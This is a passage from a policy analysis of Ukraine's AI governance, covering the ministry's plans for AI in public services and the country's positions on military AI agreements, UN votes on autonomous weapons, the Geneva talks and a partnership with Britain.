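The ministry wants to adopt AI quickly as well as regulate it. It hopes to put Ukraine among the world's top three countries for AI use in the public sector by 2030. In the strategy, it warned that slow adoption would make Ukraine less competitive, widen its productivity gap and weaken its security. It therefore proposed "managing risks, not avoiding them".

Roman Kyslyi, who heads the ministry's AI centre, made a related case in an interview with 24 Kanal, *"Від цього залежить наше майбутнє"* (2026) ("Our future depends on this"), published on 10 June. The outlet's introduction summarised his position as being that Ukraine cannot risk being cautious in the AI race. In the interview itself, he said that most training data for current models is in English and that there is more Russian than Ukrainian text online, so Russian propaganda gets into the models. He argued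 that more high-quality Ukrainian data would reduce the propaganda's share and help models understand the country. He said Ukraine could hardly match the answers of OpenAI's or Anthropic's largest models, but he thought smaller open models were good enough for most tasks. He thought it mattered more that Ukrainians' data stay in Ukraine, which is one reason the state is building its own AI infrastructure with the chipmaker Nvidia.

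Little of this conflicts with the treaty or the AI Act. Neither prevents a country from building models in its own language or storing data at home. Training data creates some tension, because the ministry wants clearer legal permission to train models on copyrighted works and public information with restricted access, and some of that information may be personal. Keeping it on Ukrainian servers protects it from foreign companies and governments but not from misuse by the Ukrainian state.

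The conflict is sharper in public services. According to dev.ua, the government wants at least 100 services on its portal to use AI by 2030, up from one. The treaty's obligations are strictest for the state, so ratification would impose them where the government plans to adopt AI fastest. If the ministry keeps to its schedule, at least 20 services will use AI before the bill creating a regulator reaches the Cabinet. Citizens could consult the planned page on algorithms and use existing legal protections, but they would have no specialised authority to handle complaints of unfair treatment by an AI system.

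A defender of the schedule could reply that making every system wait for a regulator would delay better services by years. This is persuasive for simple tasks like the ones Diia's AI agent started with, obtaining official extracts and paying fines, where mistakes are usually easy to spot and correct. It is much less persuasive for a system that helps decide who gets a disability payment, because an applicant may not know why she was refused and may badly need the money while she appeals.

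The ministry has its own reasons to want safeguards. It listed declining trust in government AI among the main threats to the strategy. It cited a September 2025 Active Group survey in which only about 40% of respondents expected AI to improve public administration and many worried about surveillance. The ministry could reduce the conflict without slowing down everywhere by making HUDERIA assessments compulsory for the riskiest public systems before the regulator exists. It says public institutions already use the method, but the online assessment in its draft plan is voluntary.

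## Military AI and the agreements that cover it

Ukraine's most urgent use of AI is on the battlefield, which neither the summit statements nor the Framework Convention covers. A footnote limits the AI Action Summit statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the earlier summits. The projects governments listed at New Delhi a year later were also civil.

Article 3 of the Framework Convention has separate exclusions for defence and national security. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", and this exclusion has no conditions. For national security, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its security interests, but it may choose to. If it does not, those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.

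If Ukraine's security service scanned faces at a railway station to look for saboteurs, the government could treat this as national security and deny the treaty's remedies to a passenger whom the software wrongly flagged. Human rights law would still protect her. If the army used the same software at the front, the treaty would not apply, although other international law would. Under martial law, many programmes could plausibly be classed as either national security or defence, so much of people's legal protection would depend on which one officials chose.

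### Which agreements reach a drone

If jamming cuts the radio link to a small attack drone after its operator has selected a tank, software on board can keep tracking the tank and steer the drone into it. None of the four summit statements applies to such a drone, and the Framework Convention would not apply even if it were in force and Ukraine had ratified it. The existing law of war does apply, and it binds both Russia and Ukraine. It requires the people who plan the attack to direct it at a military target and weigh the likely harm to civilians. The voluntary agreements on military AI described below also cover the drone.

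Now suppose the operator sends the drone to patrol a road and attack any vehicle the software classifies as military. This is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because nobody chooses the target after launch. The law of war and the voluntary agreements still apply, but no treaty deals specifically with such weapons. Governments have discussed a possible treaty in Geneva for more than a decade.

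### The voluntary agreements

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed its legally non-binding "call to action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). Ukraine supported the call.

At the same summit the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, the day of the Bletchley Declaration. Ukraine was not among them but had joined by the time it wrote to the UN in 2025. The exact date is unclear.

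Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the Political Declaration's ten measures in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. They write that it covers far more than weapons, including software for payroll and promotions, and that it adds no legal obligations. Endorsing states should take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the riskiest systems, and test each system for a well-defined use throughout its life. They should also train users not to trust the systems blindly.

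For the drone, this would mean testing whether the software can tell a tank from a tractor in fog or snow, and teaching operators when it is likely to fail. States should also have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is harder to carry out, because nobody can send a stop order to a drone whose radio link is jammed. The engineers would have to build the safeguard in beforehand, perhaps by making the drone break off its attack when the software can no longer identify the target with enough confidence.

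The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". About 60 countries backed it, including Ukraine and the United States, while about 30 others that had sent representatives, including China, did not. The blueprint says that "appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The Dutch government said the discussions would cover real developments such as Ukraine's AI-enabled drones. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, DW reported.

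Support fell when the text became more specific. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 attending countries signed, including Ukraine. The United States and China did not. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. A later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, has 45 countries. It leaves out Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are among Ukraine's closest supporters.

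*Pathways to Action*, the REAIM document from A Coruña, lists practical steps. States should carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, and soldiers should complete a period of structured training before using a system in operations. Armed forces should keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct what happened, and maintain a clear chain of command so that a person is always responsible. Software that helps commanders decide should "support, not replace" human judgement, though the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation. The signatories also warned that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it, and named superintelligence as a possibility.

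These texts are harder for Ukraine to follow than those of the civil summits, because its army uses AI in combat every day. Keeping records of each system and holding back new ones until operators have trained on them would take time that units at the front may not have. The commitments are soft, however. The A Coruña signatories "invite" states to act, sometimes only to "consider" a step, and expect them to share information only where national security allows. No outside body checks whether states comply.

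### What Ukraine told the UN

Ukraine set out its position on military AI in a 2025 submission to the UN, after the General Assembly had asked states for their views. It listed the Bletchley and Paris statements alongside the Political Declaration and the two REAIM texts that existed then. The Bletchley and Paris statements are civil texts with no rules on military AI, so they add little to Ukraine's case. Listing them does show one way Ukraine uses its signatures, which is as evidence that it uses the technology responsibly. The list omits the Seoul ministerial statement, perhaps by oversight.

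Ukraine wrote that it develops and uses military AI "exclusively to strengthen its defence capabilities", under the right to self-defence in the UN Charter. That right allows Ukraine to fight, but the law of war governs which weapons it may use and how, and applies equally to the attacker and the defender.

The submission lists six risks. Competition over AI weapons could set off a new arms race and lead to fully autonomous weapons. Enemies could hack or manipulate military systems, and armies that rely too heavily on AI could lose human control over critical processes. Weapons that are rushed into service and identify targets poorly could kill more civilians. No multilateral framework controls the spread of AI weapons, and some armies may use them without regard for the law of war.

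The list is frank for a country in Ukraine's position, since a wartime army is under heavy pressure to rush weapons into service. But Ukraine did not explain how its own forces guard against these risks. States that endorse the Political Declaration agree to release appropriate information about how they implement it, and the submission would have been an obvious place to do so. Ukraine also proposed no limits on autonomous weapons. It offered to take part in new initiatives and supported further discussion at the UN, including in the Security Council.

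### The votes on autonomous weapons

Ukraine had been more reserved when the UN General Assembly voted directly on lethal autonomous weapons, and abstained (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). The Assembly adopted the resolution on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which are among the countries that feel most threatened by Russia, also abstained. Fear of Russia cannot fully explain the abstentions, because Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, voted in favour. So did Britain and the United States.

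Three weeks later, on 24 December, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which Ukraine co-sponsored. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). Ukraine was evidently more comfortable with a text about using military AI responsibly than with one that singled out a type of weapon it might need.

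On 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted another resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the countries that voted against it or abstained, and Ukraine is not among them. Ukraine therefore either voted in favour or was one of the 16 members, out of 193, that did not vote.

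| Country | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Abstained | In favour or did not vote |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania | Abstained | In favour or did not vote |
| Poland, Türkiye, China | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Against |
| United States | In favour | Against |
| Russia, Belarus, North Korea | Against | Against |

If Ukraine did vote in favour, the resolution's modest wording may have been part of the reason. The Assembly urged governments to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but did not open them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that the resolution did not even require another round of informal consultations.

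Ukraine gave no explanation of its own when the committee that prepares these resolutions voted on the text that autumn. Britain read out a statement for a group of states that may have included Ukraine, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list the group's members.

### Geneva, November 2026

The talks on a possible treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block an agreement. In November 2025 Ukraine, the EU and seven other countries submitted the European Union's *Working paper* (2025), which called the convention an essential part of the law of war and urged every state to join.

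The parties began a review conference on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of the year, and seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations. Russia stalled the UN effort as the deadline approached, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

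Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates settled for two more years of talks. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Countries can use the time to propose binding or optional rules, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained. It is unclear what Ukraine argued for at the conference, but it was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations.

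### The case for a treaty and the case of a state under attack

Supporters of a treaty begin with the problem of weapons that choose their own targets. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that the users of such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike. Commanders have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and it is hard to see how they can do so without knowing the target. It is also hard to assign responsibility if a patrolling drone destroys an ambulance, because the commander can blame the software and the programmer can blame the commander who launched the drone.

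The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

Delay also carries risks. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, described the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds that help make automated warfare seem normal. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, wrote that the war in Ukraine has made these weapons "a battlefield reality". Activists quoted by ABC News were more cautious, saying that armies have used drones that strike independently in some instances, but not yet widely. If the activists are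 right, governments still have some time to agree on limits before armies depend on such weapons.

Ukraine has its own reasons to want a treaty. Russian autonomous weapons would strike Ukrainian soldiers and towns first. Ukraine has also complained to the UN that no framework exists to stop such weapons from spreading.

One argument against Ukraine accepting limits on military AI is that Russia is unlikely to accept them. Ukraine has fewer soldiers, and it partly compensates with software that lets one operator handle several drones or lets a drone finish its attack despite jamming. If Ukraine gave this up and Russia did not, Ukrainians would die as a result. Breaches would also be hard to prove, because a drone that needs an operator to choose the target and one that selects its own may differ only in their software. At A Coruña, Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans called this kind of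 problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain free.

This can weaken even a treaty already in force, such as the convention banning anti-personnel mines. When the General Assembly voted on a resolution about the convention in December 2025, several countries were reportedly planning to leave the treaty, according to the United Nations. Russia cast the only vote against the resolution.

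Russia's conduct is a strong argument against Ukraine limiting itself alone and a fairly strong one against ratifying a treaty that Russia rejects, but a much weaker one against joining negotiations. Ukraine could help write a treaty and then wait to see whether Russia joined. Taking part would also let it argue for rules that allow the first drone, whose operator chooses the tank, and restrict machines that hunt people. A sceptic could answer that negotiations might lead Ukraine's European suppliers to join a ban and stop sending components for the weapons it covered, even if Ukraine had not signed. That risk is real, but it would exist even if Ukraine stayed away, and Ukraine would have a better chance of reducing it by taking part.

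### The agreement with Britain

While the UN talks dragged on, Ukraine agreed to a military AI partnership with the UK, one of its main allies. President Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, issued the *Joint Declaration of Intent* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) on 24 August 2026. The partnership aims to develop AI-enabled weapons and other military systems faster, to strengthen Ukraine on the battlefield and prepare both countries' armed forces for future wars.

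The British and Ukrainian governments plan to develop AI models together and set up secure ways to share data and computing power. Companies will build and test systems for agreed military problems, while universities work on autonomy, cyber security and synthetic data (artificial data for training models). Ukraine's main contribution is its combat experience, which Britain cannot get from exercises. Each country keeps control of its own data, which is of some value to Ukraine because its records of real fighting are hard to replace.

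The two leaders promised "safe, responsible" use of AI and joint work on assurance, meaning checks that a system does what it should. They did not mention the law of war or human control over weapons, although both countries had endorsed the A Coruña text six months earlier. The omission shows the leaders' priorities but does not release either country from the law.

The declaration creates no legal obligations, as the UK Prime Minister's Office states. The two sides said they would begin with pilot projects and bring forward further arrangements "within the next few months". Those arrangements will matter more than the declaration, because they will have to settle who gets access to which data and who tests a system before soldiers use it.

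### Who acted for Ukraine

Mintsyfra does not appear in any of these military agreements. The two leaders made the declaration with Britain and left its delivery to "senior Defence leads". Ukraine's diplomats in New York cast its votes in the General Assembly. The submission to the UN names no ministry, and it is unclear which officials endorsed the REAIM texts and the Political Declaration.

Ministers have moved between digital affairs and defence, so readers could easily credit Mintsyfra by mistake with Ukraine's support for military AI agreements. Fedorov was still digital minister when Ukraine backed the Blueprint in 2024, but he had been defence minister for three weeks when Ukraine signed the A Coruña document. Ferchuk moved from defence to digital affairs in July 2026.

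In the White Paper of June 2024, Mintsyfra called for an international convention on military AI. Six months later, Ukraine's diplomats abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want a convention and still dislike a particular resolution, but Ukraine has not publicly said what terms it could accept in a convention.
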